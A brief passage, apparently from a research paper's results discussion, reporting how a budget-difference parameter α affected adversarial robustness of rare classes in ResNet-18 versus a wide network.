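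Increasing α, which controls only the difference between the classes' budgets, improved robustness up to a point and then reduced it. So the unequal budgets contributed to the gain, and scarcity alone did not determine how vulnerable the rare classes were. The method helped less in ResNet-18 than in the wide network, which again suggests that a larger network has more capacity to protect the weak classes.
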